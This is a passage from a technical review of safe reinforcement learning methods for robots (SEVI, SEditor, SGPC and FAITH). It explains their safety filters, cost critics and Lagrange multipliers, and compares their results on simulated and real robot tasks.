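In the USB task, a Franka arm must pick up a connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas on a motherboard. Each method trained on the real robot in three separate three-hour sessions. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the finished policy over 50 attempts. "Conventional critic" is a Recovery RL-style system that estimates only risk but uses the same recovery policy as SEVI.

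| Method | Unsafe events | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy with no filter | 56 | 0.71 |
| Conventional critic | 35 | 0.68 |
| SEVI, switching on risk only | 32 | 0.66 |
| SEVI, switching on risk or uncertainty | 15 | 0.83 |

Using both criteria reduced unsafe events by 57% compared with the conventional critic. Most of the improvement came from the uncertainty criterion, because the new critic was hardly better than the conventional one when the system switched policies based on risk alone. Three sessions per method is a small sample, but the differences between methods were large compared with the variation between sessions. On two simulated tasks, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% and 13%.

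The critic still missed many failures in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, it detected 57% of the unsafe trajectories, compared with 82% in familiar conditions. It also wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones. In the same unfamiliar conditions, the conventional critic detected 51% of the unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged 35% of the safe ones. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI gives no formal guarantee against violations.

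Both systems succeed without relabelling, which seems to conflict with the block extraction result, where Recovery RL rarely completed the task unless it relabelled actions. The difference may arise because both systems' task policies start with successful demonstrations, so they propose fewer actions that need correcting. But Recovery RL also had some task demonstrations in block extraction, and neither 2026 paper tests its system with and without relabelling, so the cause remains unclear.

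A complete handover can also make the robot's movements less efficient. Early in training, SEVI may switch repeatedly between policies near a failure boundary, because the recovery policy moves the robot away and the task policy then proposes the same kind of unsafe action again. In the USB session for which Shithil and Liu published learning curves, interventions became less frequent as the task policy improved. But the recovery policy still does not minimize its corrections, so even a slightly unsafe proposal can lead to a large detour.

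## SEditor, where a second policy adjusts every action

SEditor, which Yu and colleagues released in January 2022 and published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that year, passes every proposed action through a safety policy that can leave it alone, change it a little or reverse it. A small change is often enough when an action is only slightly unsafe. The designer doesn't have to set a threshold for when the safety policy takes over. The system learns what is dangerous from its own accidents, without needing violations collected in advance, so it has to train in a simulator or somewhere a collision does no harm.

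### How a proposal becomes an action

At each step, the task policy observes the state s and proposes an action â. The safety policy receives both s and â and outputs a correction Δa. Yu and colleagues call the two policies the utility maximiser and the safety editor. The robot executes

a = clip(â + 2Δa),

where "clip" moves any component outside the permitted range back to the nearest end of it.

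Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). If the task policy proposes 0.6 and the correction is −0.1, the car steers at 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The factor of 2 lets the safety policy fully override the task policy. A proposal of 1 with a correction of −1 gives 1 − 2 = −1, whereas without the factor the result would be 0. A correction of −1 produces full left steering whatever the proposal, because â − 2 is never above −1.

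Adding a correction suits tasks in which danger is occasional. A robot crossing open floor needs no correction, so the safety policy's output should be near zero most of the time, and it only has to learn the exceptions.

SEditor's safety policy is a neural network that outputs each correction directly, whereas the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues calculates it from a linear one-step model. SEditor's policy trains on a cost critic's estimates, so in the earlier rover examples it can learn to brake while there is still room to stop.

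### Two objectives and one multiplier

SEditor has two critics, Q(s, a) for reward and Q_c(s, a) for cost. Yu and colleagues count cost as a negative reward, so a Q_c of −3 means an expected future cost of 3. Both critics estimate what will follow if the two policies keep acting together after this step.

The task policy's objective is to maximise

E[Q(s, a)],

where a is the action after editing. Cost and λ do not appear in it. The safety policy's objective is to maximise

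E[−D + λQ_c(s, a)], where D = max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)).

D is a hinge loss. The penalty equals the amount by which the edit lowers the reward value, and it is zero if the edit does not lower that value.

Take an edit that lowers the reward value from 10 to 8 and improves the cost value from −3 to −0.5. If the safety policy leaves the proposal alone, D is 0 and its objective is −3λ. If it makes the edit, D is 2 and its objective is −2 − 0.5λ. The edit is better when

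−2 − 0.5λ > −3λ, which means λ > 0.8.

At λ = 0.5, the proposed action scores −1.5 and the edited action scores −2.25, so the safety policy leaves the proposal unchanged. At λ = 1, the scores are −3 and −2.5, so it makes the edit.

SEditor therefore still uses a Lagrange multiplier, but only to train the safety policy. Whenever an edit gives up some reward value, the safety policy's objective is Q(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a) − Q(s, â). The edit cannot change the last term, so this is equivalent to the ordinary Lagrangian objective. SEditor moves the conflict between reward and cost into the safety policy rather than removing it, so the task policy can be trained only to maximize reward.

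The hinge matters when an edit raises the reward value or leaves it unchanged. If the edit in the example had raised the reward value from 10 to 11, D would be zero, and the safety policy would make the edit for any positive λ. Its objective would not favor another edit that reached 12 at the same cost, because the task policy is responsible for finding more reward.

One weakness of this rule is that D depends on Q(s, â), the value of an action that the robot may never execute. The critic learns from executed actions, so if the safety policy always changes a certain proposal, the critic has to extrapolate that proposal's value. The effect is limited because an error in Q(s, â) can switch the reward term on or off but does not change the direction in which that term pushes the edit.

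### Updating λ from the violation rate

After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates λ in the usual way, using the gap between the average cost per step and a target rate. The two policies train on stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policies, but the λ update uses only the newest batch because λ should reflect how often the current system violates the limit.

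In the Safety Gym experiments, the target was 0.0005 violations per step, or one every 2,000 steps. The algorithm ran 32 simulated robots in parallel and trained after each had taken five steps, so a batch covered 160 steps. At the target rate, most batches contain no violation, so their rate is 0.0005 below the target. A batch with one violation has a rate of 1/160 = 0.00625, which is 0.00575 above it. One violation therefore raises λ about as much as 11 or 12 violation-free batches lower it, so the updates balance on average at the target rate, but the increases are rare and large.

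This update is the integral control that Stooke and colleagues found prone to oscillation, so using two policies does not by itself prevent oscillation. Yu and colleagues set the learning rate for λ to 0.01, compared with 0.0003 for the networks, so that λ would rise quickly if violations continued.

Unlike Recovery RL, SEditor stores the executed action in the task policy's experience, without relabelling. In the terms of Markgraf and colleagues, it treats the filter as part of the policy. This can cause action aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action. For example, if the correction is 0.5, proposals of 0.8 and 0.9 both give a steering command of 1 after clipping, so the task policy gets no signal to prefer one over the other.

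### Fourteen tasks with a strict target

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine random seeds for each method. In Safety Gym, a Point or Car robot had to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal. Each task had an easier version and a harder one with a larger map and more obstacles. The layout changed every episode, so the robot could not memorise where the obstacles were. Each step in contact with an obstacle counted as one violation, so ten steps of contact used up the allowance for 20,000 steps.

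The original Safety Gym experiments allowed 25 violations in a 1,000-step episode. The new target was 0.5, and the researchers found that the robots' standard sensor was too coarse to meet it. The sensor is a simulated lidar, which measures distances in many directions. The original version has 16 sectors, each about 39 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 metre, and detects only the centres of objects, so it can't measure how close the robot is to the corner of a box. The replacement has 64 rays that stop at an object's surface and so detect its shape. Every method was tested with the new sensor, which makes the comparison between them fair, but their scores can't be compared with results from the standard benchmark.

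In the first racing task, the car must complete a random track quickly and incurs a cost for every step off the track. In the second, it may leave the track but must not hit the obstacles on it. The car observes a bird's-eye image, its speed, and its wheel angles.

The experiments compared SEditor with four baselines. The first two, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, a similar method that penalises large changes to the policy, train a single policy only on fresh experience. The third was SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and a policy network twice the usual size, to match the combined capacity of SEditor's two policies. The fourth was SAC with no cost limit.

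Yu and colleagues combined reward and safety in one number, the safety-weighted utility:

min(1, target violation rate / actual violation rate) × (score / score of unconstrained SAC).

The score is the success rate in Safety Gym and the episode return in racing. A method that succeeds 90% as often as SAC but has twice the permitted violations gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. One that succeeds 60% as often and meets the target gets 0.6. A method gains nothing by reducing violations below the target, but it can get more than 1 by doing better at the task than SAC.

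The table gives average scores over the last tenth of training.

| Method | 12 Safety Gym tasks | Racing | Racing with obstacles | All 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEditor | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, doubled network | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| FOCOPS | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| SAC with no limit | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

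The comparison with the doubled SAC-Lagrangian is more informative than those with PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. Those two methods missed the violation target on all 12 Safety Gym tasks, but they discard old experience after each update and the researchers expected them to need many more steps, so their low scores are weak evidence about single policies in general.

SEditor clearly outperformed every baseline on seven of the Safety Gym tasks and roughly matched the best baseline on the other five. On four of the Car tasks, it succeeded about as often as unconstrained SAC but had up to 200 times fewer violations. It was also the only method that met the target in the racing tasks.

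Some of SEditor's scores are high partly because SAC did badly. On the harder box-pushing task with the Point robot, SEditor scored 1.78 because it succeeded far more often than SAC, even though SAC had no limit. In the first racing task, SAC often got lost away from the track because nothing discouraged it from leaving. If every Safety Gym score above 1 counts as 1, SEditor's average falls from 1.12 to 0.97, still well above the doubled SAC-Lagrangian's, which stays at 0.74.

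A smaller test used the original version of one task, PointGoal1, with its standard sensor and looser limit. After 5 million steps, SEditor had a return of about 24, averaged over four seeds, against a published result of about 22 for the PID method of Stooke and colleagues and 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. After 10 million steps, the figures were 27, 23 and 13. All three met the limit. PID control came much closer to SEditor than PPO-Lagrangian did, but Yu and colleagues left it out of the main comparison, which therefore understates the competition.

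### Whether separation explains the advantage

Yu and colleagues give two reasons why two policies should learn more easily than one. The first is that the safety policy gets feedback sooner. A robot may need hundreds of steps to reach a goal, but a collision usually follows soon after the action that causes it. If the safety policy trains separately, it can therefore become competent while the task policy is still searching for the goal.

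No experiment tests this directly. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 for both critics and did not vary how far ahead either one predicted. One of the failures they illustrate also shows that safety can require foresight. In the harder button task, the Point robot accelerated too much at the start and slid into a moving obstacle, because by the time the obstacle was close, the robot could not stop on the slippery floor.

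The other reason is what the SEditor paper calls guarded exploration. Early in training, a single Lagrangian policy has rarely reached the goal but has often hit obstacles. The easiest way for it to improve is to avoid obstacles by staying near the start, which keeps it from finding the goal. In SEditor, the task policy can keep proposing to drive forward while the safety policy steers the robot around obstacles. The robot keeps exploring, and if it reaches the goal, the task policy learns from the reward.

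The researchers looked for this effect on one map of the harder Point goal task. They took each method's policy after 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of training and drew 100 paths for each. Unconstrained SAC found the goal early but drove straight through the obstacles. The doubled SAC-Lagrangian had learned to avoid the obstacles after 10% of training, but its paths stayed in a small region and it took longer to find the goal. PPO-Lagrangian was still hitting obstacles at 50%. SEditor's paths soon spread through the gaps between obstacles and later settled into routes to the goal. This is consistent with guarded exploration, but the evidence comes from a single map, and the researchers did not measure how much ground each method covered across the 12 tasks.

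SAC-Lagrangian with a doubled network still fell well short of SEditor, so SEditor's extra parameters are not the main cause of its advantage. But SEditor also differs from that baseline in its hinge loss and in how it combines the two policies' outputs, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from having a separate safety policy.

Yu and colleagues also built a version in which the safety policy sees the proposed action but outputs a complete action of its own instead of a correction. This version still has two policies with separate objectives, but its task performance on Safety Gym was clearly worse than the full SEditor's. Part of SEditor's advantage there must therefore come from making small changes to the proposed action, not just from having two policies.

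Longer training narrows the gap, which suggests that much of the benefit is faster learning. After 10 million steps on the Safety Gym tasks, SEditor scored 1.04 and the doubled SAC-Lagrangian 0.89. These scores are relative to SAC's performance at 10 million steps, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. SEditor was ahead on seven tasks, level on three and behind on two. About two thirds of the remaining difference in the averages came from the two harder box-pushing tasks, and with scores capped at 1 the averages were 0.98 and 0.89. SEditor kept a small lead after both methods stopped improving, but a designer who can easily run many simulation steps would gain less from it than the headline scores suggest.

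### When small edits and reward values matter

The researchers tested the hinge loss by replacing it with the squared distance between the proposed and edited actions, which most safety layers minimise. This made little difference in Safety Gym but greatly reduced the return in racing, and on the track with obstacles the car hardly improved during training. The version that outputs a complete action did poorly in Safety Gym but came close to the full SEditor in racing.

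The size of the corrections explains both findings. In a Safety Gym box-pushing task, most of the trained system's corrections were close to zero, while in racing with obstacles, many were close to −1 or 1. A small change in an action usually has a small effect on reward, so distance is a reasonable substitute for lost reward value in the box-pushing task, but a poor one when the car needs large corrections.

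One recorded episode shows how the hinge loss differs from a squared-distance penalty. A car returns to the track with an obstacle directly ahead. The task policy proposes steering left, and the safety policy steers right. The car can pass the obstacle on either side, so the edit loses no reward value and the hinge loss is zero. A squared-distance penalty would discourage this harmless edit because the two actions are far apart. Later, the car is on the very edge of the track and about to miss its next reward. The safety policy turns the wheel slightly less than the task policy proposed, to avoid an obstacle. The squared distance is small because the actions are nearly the same, but the edit incurs a hinge loss because it sharply lowers the reward value.

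The large corrections also mean that the trained safety policy often chose the steering or braking itself, since a correction near −1 or 1 fixes that part of the action almost regardless of the proposal. It could do this without ruining the lap because its objective also penalizes lost reward. A safety policy trained only to reduce cost might have stopped the car.

### Violations during training and a moving target for the task policy

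SEditor's target applies to the average violation rate once training has progressed, and nothing limits the number of violations before then. Yu and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for the finished system either. In the training curves, the violation rate sometimes rose back above the target after reaching it. The researchers suggest that the networks have to generalise correctly to every new layout, and that learning about one hazard can make a network forget another.

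A stricter target takes more steps to check. If violations were independent, an observer would need to see about 6,000 steps without one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2,000, and about 3 million to be equally confident that it was below one in a million. At that level, updates to λ would also have no useful signal for most of training.

Yu and colleagues recommend that a designer who already has a good task policy keep training it alongside the safety policy, rather than freezing it. The filtered dynamics change whenever the edits change, so a policy that was optimal without edits may no longer be optimal with them. Yu and colleagues left experiments with pretrained policies to later work.

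*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) freezes the task policy, which the SEditor paper advises against. Its safety policy observes the task policy's proposed action and adds a clipped correction, much as in SEditor, while training encourages it to change the action as little as possible. The SEditor paper's advice concerns the best attainable reward, not safety, so freezing can still be sensible if edits are small and rare. However, a frozen task policy cannot learn a different route when the safety policy keeps blocking its usual one. *FAITH* (2026) also uses a clipped additive correction, but to move actions toward a learned set of acceptable actions instead of weighing cost against reward value.

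### SGPC, which uses corrected actions only for training

A system can also use safer alternatives as examples for a single policy, which then acts without a filter. *SGPC* (Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint; Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds this step to existing Lagrangian methods. It finds the alternatives through a short random search during each policy update, rather than with a second neural network.

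For each stored state, the search starts from the action a that the current policy would take. It generates a few nearby alternatives by adding random noise, keeps the original action as one candidate, and asks the cost critic about all of them. It then selects the change Δa with the lowest value of

0.1 × (size of Δa) + (predicted cost above the limit),

where the size is the sum of the absolute changes in each component. Suppose the limit is 25 and the critic predicts a cost of 28 for the original action. Leaving it unchanged scores 3. A change of size 0.2 with a predicted cost of 26 scores 0.02 + 1 = 1.02, and a change of size 0.5 with a predicted cost of 24 scores 0.05. The search selects the last one, and training pulls the policy towards that action. If the original action is already within the limit, the best change is zero and there is no pull.

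The robot always executes the policy's own action rather than the selected alternative, both during and after training. SEditor, by contrast, must keep its safety policy after training, because the task policy has only learned to act with its proposals corrected.

A second multiplier, μ, sets the strength of the pull. It grows whenever the search finds a better alternative and otherwise stays the same. Because μ does not fall when λ does, the pull returns immediately at its previous strength if the policy crosses the limit again. This is meant to reduce the oscillation of ordinary Lagrangian methods. The final training objective weights this guided version and the original Lagrangian objective equally.

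Liu and colleagues added SGPC to SAC and TD3 with Lagrange multipliers and tested both on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used five seeds, a cost limit of 25 and 1 or 3 million training steps, depending on the task. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The table shows average return followed by average cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3 with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
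| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |
| Walker | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,926 / 0.8 |
| Point Goal | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
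| Car Goal | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
| Point Button | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

Both versions of SGPC kept the average cost within the limit on every task. With SAC, SGPC also had a higher return than the ordinary Lagrangian version on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the ordinary version had exceeded the limit. With TD3, SGPC had a lower return on seven tasks, and on four of those the ordinary version had also met the limit. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary version had a higher return and a lower cost.

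SGPC compared better with the other methods when the limit was stricter. On four tasks with a limit of 5, both of its versions kept the average cost within the limit every time. The five baselines, which included PID versions of SAC and TD3, exceeded it in 13 of their 20 results. Individual episodes still varied widely. With SAC on Point Goal under the standard limit of 25, the average cost was 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes went well over the limit.

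At the standard limit, SGPC typically left about half of the allowed cost unused in the navigation tasks, which reduced its reward. On Car Goal, CVPO, an earlier method that trains a single policy, earned a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 23.5, while SAC with SGPC earned 31.8 at a cost of 13.0. One likely reason for the unused cost is that the search compares each action's predicted cost with the limit, although the limit applies to the average. The delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, but the search would try to correct every fast trip if it could reach the slow route from there. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra constraint leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if that policy already satisfies it, and the robot's best policy does not.

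The pull towards the alternative action seems essential. When only this pull was removed, the SAC version's return fell from 2,886 to 1,580 on Ant and from 2,831 to 861 on Walker. Searching more candidates did not reliably help. On Hopper, the SAC version had an average cost of 4.0 with 16 candidates but 41.9 with 64, far above the limit. The search relies entirely on the cost critic, so a larger search has more chances to find an action whose cost the critic underestimates.

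Liu and colleagues discuss SEditor as related work but do not test it, so their results do not settle whether a correction is more useful during training or execution.

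## FAITH, a learned safety filter tested on a humanoid robot

FAITH, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Amazon released in 2026, is a safety filter for robots that work near people. Like SEditor, it uses a neural network to add a correction to every action the task policy proposes, but this network learns to make the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. When no action can prevent a violation, for example after the robot is pushed hard towards a bystander, the network favours the least harmful action.

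### Worst future harm instead of total cost

The designer supplies a harm function h(s), which is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation. For the humanoid, h measures how far any part of the robot's body has entered a protected region, such as the space around a person, and it is negative while the robot stays outside. Peak harm is the highest value that h reaches from the current state onward.

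Peak harm and total cost can rank the same two outcomes differently. Suppose each step inside the region adds 1 to the total cost. A robot that reaches 1 centimetre into the region for 30 steps has a total cost of 30, and one that swings an arm 20 centimetres into it for two steps has a total cost of 2. The second robot has the lower total cost, but its peak harm is 20 times greater.

FAITH's critic, Q(s, a), estimates the lowest peak harm the robot can still achieve after taking action a in state s. In its ideal form it satisfies the Bellman equation

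Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. If Q is zero or less, some sequence of later actions avoids violation for ever. Take the rover that needs 4 metres to stop, and let h be minus its distance from a line it must not cross. If it brakes fully from 5 metres away, it stops with a metre to spare, so Q is −1. From 3 metres away it overshoots by a metre, so Q is 1. FAITH has to learn these values from experience.

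The minimum in the equation makes FAITH's critic more permissive than those of Recovery RL and SEditor, which estimate what will happen if the current system keeps acting. FAITH's critic assumes that the robot will do whatever is safest from the next step onwards. An action is then acceptable if it leaves a safe way to continue, even one the task policy would not choose, because the filter will also check the next proposed action. The perfect filter of Oh and colleagues applies the same test.

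A robot with 29 joints has too many possible actions to try them all and find this minimum. FAITH therefore trains a backup actor, a network that outputs the action with the lowest predicted peak harm in each state. The algorithm uses that action's predicted harm in place of the minimum when it trains the critic. The robot doesn't need the backup actor or the critic after training.

### Why the critic discounts later danger

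Learning from the equation above is difficult because it can have several solutions. Suppose a robot is standing still in a safe place, where h is −1, and can stay there for ever. The correct value is −1, but Q = max(−1, Q) also holds if Q is 5. A critic that started with an estimate of 5 would never correct it. FAITH avoids this by training the critic towards a discounted target,

y = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q(s′, μ(s′))},

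where μ is the backup actor and γ is a number below 1. For the standing robot, −1 is now the only solution.

The drawback is that the critic can fail to detect violations far in the future. If h stays at −1 for k steps and then rises to 1, the discounted value is −1 + 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative when k is 69 or more, so even a perfectly trained critic would classify the state as safe although a violation is certain. At the humanoid's 50 decisions per second, 69 steps take about 1.4 seconds. Raising γ extends this horizon but makes the critic converge more slowly.

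Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *λ-Reachability* that critics trained on this kind of target can also miss much closer danger. They used a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid in FAITH's tests, and trained each critic for 2,000 steps. On flat ground, the critic classified as safe 49% of the states that led to a loss of balance. When the robot also had to avoid flying balls, the critic missed 60% of the states that led to a violation. With this target, each update carries information about a violation back only one step, so the critic takes a long time to learn to detect danger early. Chen and colleagues instead trained the critic on the highest harm observed over a randomly chosen stretch of up to 200 steps, which reduced these error rates to 0.2% and 6%.

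These critics predicted the outcome of a fixed policy, not of the safest possible one, so their error rates do not carry over directly to FAITH. FAITH also cannot simply adopt the longer targets, because a recorded trajectory includes the harm that followed the robot's actions, which may be greater than if the robot had tried to escape.

### The filter and its penalty weight

The filter takes the state s and the proposed action a, and the robot executes

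a_exec = clip(a + Δ(s, a)),

where Δ is the correction. Training minimises the loss

‖a_exec − a‖² + w·max(0, Q(s, a_exec) + δ).

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is zero if the critic predicts that the action is safe by at least a margin δ, and otherwise grows with the predicted harm. The penalty weight w sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the action a is a single number, the task policy proposes 0.8, the critic predicts a peak harm of a − 0.5, and δ is zero, so any action up to 0.5 is safe. A weight of w = 0.2 is too small, because the loss is lowest at 0.7, which is still unsafe. With w = 0.6, the loss is lowest at 0.5. In this ideal case, any larger weight gives the same action, because the penalty is already zero at 0.5.

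FAITH starts training with a filter that changes almost nothing, then raises w up to a set maximum. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, w does not depend on how often the robot violates its limit.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) presented an earlier filter, based on the same kind of critic, for assisting racing drivers. That filter solves an optimisation problem at every time step to find the smallest safe correction. FAITH's filter learns to output an approximate solution directly, so the robot needs only one pass through the network.

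### When every action is unsafe

When no action is safe, a filter that must find the nearest safe action has no solution, but FAITH's loss still has a minimum. In the example, if a push raises the predicted harm to a + 1.5 and actions range from −1 to 1, even the least harmful action, −1, gives a predicted harm of 0.5. With w = 2, the loss is lowest at an action of −0.2, which gives a predicted harm of 1.3. With w = 3.6 or more, the filter chooses −1. The system does not have to detect that no safe action exists or switch to another controller.

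*FAITH* gives a bound on how far the filter's choice can be from the least harmful action. Let a_w be the action that minimises the loss and a_Q the action with the lowest predicted harm. The loss at a_w cannot be greater than the loss at a_Q, so

‖a_w − a‖² + wQ(s, a_w) ≤ ‖a_Q − a‖² + wQ(s, a_Q).

The margin δ appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives

Q(s, a_w) − Q(s, a_Q) ≤ D²/w,

where D is the largest distance between any two permitted actions. Doubling the weight halves the bound. In the example with w = 2, D is 2, so the bound is 2, and the actual excess is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8.

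The bound is weaker for robots with many joints. If each of 29 joint commands could range from −1 to 1, D² would be 29 × 4 = 116, and w would have to be 1,160 to guarantee a predicted harm within 0.1 of the minimum. The bound also assumes that the filter minimises its loss exactly for every input, and it does not account for errors in the critic's predictions of harm.

### Training the task policy through the filter

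The task policy learns with PPO from reward alone. Its proposed actions pass through the filter, so it trains in the filtered dynamics. The filter stays fixed during each policy update. PPO stores the proposed action instead of the executed one, a practice called action relabelling. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig note in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that this is necessary for algorithms such as PPO that learn only from the current policy's data. PPO's update depends on how likely the policy was to choose the stored action, so that action should be the one the policy proposed.

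The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues would apply if the filter were perfect, but FAITH's learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

A filter that prevents violations also removes examples from which the critic learns. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, and prove that the error bound on a learned estimate of feasibility grows as violations become a smaller share of the data. FAITH keeps old transitions, including violations, in a large store of experience and sometimes lets the backup actor control the robot during training. The critic, the backup actor and the filter learn from these episodes, but the task policy does not.

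### Results on a moving particle and a simulated car

The simplest test is the double integrator, a particle that moves along a line and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. It must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. The best safe strategy is to head for an edge and brake just in time to stop there. The researchers compared FAITH with four alternatives:

- RCRL, from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), trains one policy to earn reward under a limit on peak harm, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state;
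- RC-CRPO, which the FAITH researchers adapted from an earlier method, trains one policy by alternating between updates for reward and updates for safety;
- PPO with a penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of any positive harm from the reward;
- ROCBF filters actions with a control barrier function, using a simplified model in which the robot can change its velocity instantly.

The researchers trained each method three times and kept the safest of three late versions from each run, judged on separate test episodes. From starting states where safety was possible, FAITH had no violations and the highest return among the methods that stayed safe, −220.64. The exact solution, which is available for such a simple system, had a return of −219.37. In 350 of the 4,096 evaluation episodes, the particle started too fast and too close to an edge to stop in time. FAITH braked immediately in these episodes,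 and its average peak harm was 0.1499, the same as the exact solution's. PPO with a penalty weight of 100 tied with them for the lowest peak harm.

RCRL's results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attribute to instability when a policy and its multipliers are adjusted together. Zhang and colleagues designed ALaM to fix this instability in networks of state-wise multipliers, but FAITH's tests did not include ALaM. RCRL's poor result is therefore weak evidence against state-wise Lagrangian methods in general.

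The second test was Car-Circle, the Circle task from Safety Gymnasium with a simulated car. FAITH had no violations and a return of 19.20, while all the other methods had some violations. The researchers again ran each method three times, and they tested FAITH on no other task from this standard benchmark.

### Keeping a humanoid away from people

The main experiments used a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints. The robot had to keep all 31 of its body parts out of a protected region, which it detected with 64 simulated lidar beams. A fall did not count as a violation if the robot stayed outside the region.

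In Walking-Avoid, the robot started from rest and had to follow a velocity command. It could always have stayed safe by standing still. In Push-Avoid, the simulator also pushed it at the start of each episode. The reward penalized contact forces, most heavily on the head and hands, to encourage the robot to protect its most fragile parts in a fall.

For comparison, the researchers trained a walking policy with no safety filter and then used ROCBF to adjust its velocity commands. ROCBF's gain controls how quickly the robot may approach the region, and at a gain of zero the robot may not move any closer. The researchers left out the other methods because those methods performed poorly on the humanoid. Each result comes from 4,096 episodes. The last column gives average peak harm in the Push-Avoid episodes where every method failed.

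| Method | Walking-Avoid: safety | Walking-Avoid: return | Push-Avoid: safety | Push-Avoid: return | Push-Avoid: peak harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| ROCBF, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| ROCBF, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
| ROCBF, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| ROCBF, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
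| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had violations in two episodes. ROCBF with a gain of 0.1 was equally safe but had an 8% lower return. With a gain of 1, it almost matched FAITH's return but had violations in 12 episodes. FAITH had the best combination of return and safety, but ROCBF, a much simpler filter, came close when its gain was well chosen.

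The Push-Avoid results favour FAITH less clearly. Its safety rate was 0.93 percentage points higher than the best ROCBF setting's, a difference of 38 episodes out of 4,096. A difference of this size between two independent samples could easily be due to chance. FAITH's return was also 31% lower than with the same ROCBF setting and 35% lower than without a filter. In the episodes where every method failed, FAITH had the lowest average peak harm, but the standard deviation of 0.184 was larger than the average.

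The low return is partly due to what the researchers asked the filter to do. After a hard push, FAITH lets the robot lose its balance and fall away from the protected region, although the reward depends on walking at the commanded velocity. Nobody programmed this behaviour or rewarded it. ROCBF can only change the walking velocity, while FAITH's filter changes the targets for all 29 joints, which gives it more ways to move the body out of the region.

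The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because FAITH's task policy learned with its filter in place, while ROCBF filtered the commands of a policy that had trained without it. ROCBF's results might have improved if the walking policy had trained with ROCBF in place.

### What the ablations reveal about the mechanism

To find out how much each component contributes, the researchers changed one at a time. The table shows average return followed by safety rate.

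| Version | Double integrator | Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Full FAITH | −220.64 / 100% | 19.20 / 100% |
| Task policy trained without the filter | −230.45 / 97.52% | 8.96 / 98.44% |
| New task policy trained through the finished filter | −221.09 / 99.98% | 18.46 / 100% |
| No training episodes under the backup actor | −221.63 / 83.87% | 18.17 / 97.66% |
| Random search in place of the filter network | −220.65 / 100% | 18.84 / 96.88% |
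| A quarter of the maximum penalty weight | −208.23 / 0.01% | 18.98 / 95.31% |
| Half the maximum penalty weight | −220.45 / 99.99% | 18.50 / 99.48% |
| Double the maximum penalty weight | −221.42 / 100% | 17.92 / 100% |

When the task policy was not trained through the filter, its return on Car-Circle fell by more than half, probably because the policy had not adapted to the filter's corrections. A new policy trained through the finished filter did almost as well as the original. The policy and the filter therefore do not have to learn together, and a designer could build one filter and reuse it for other tasks with the same robot and safety requirement.

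Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the same question with PPO on a simulated drone. Their filter used a model of the drone's motion to check that a safe path remained after each action. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that went slightly beyond its permitted area. They trained one group of policies through the filter, with safe starting states and penalties for corrections, and another group without these measures. When both groups were tested with the filter on, the first averaged a return of 214.1 and the second 200.2. A well-chosen penalty for violations raised the second group's return to 210.3, so training through the filter brought much less benefit on the drone than on Car-Circle.

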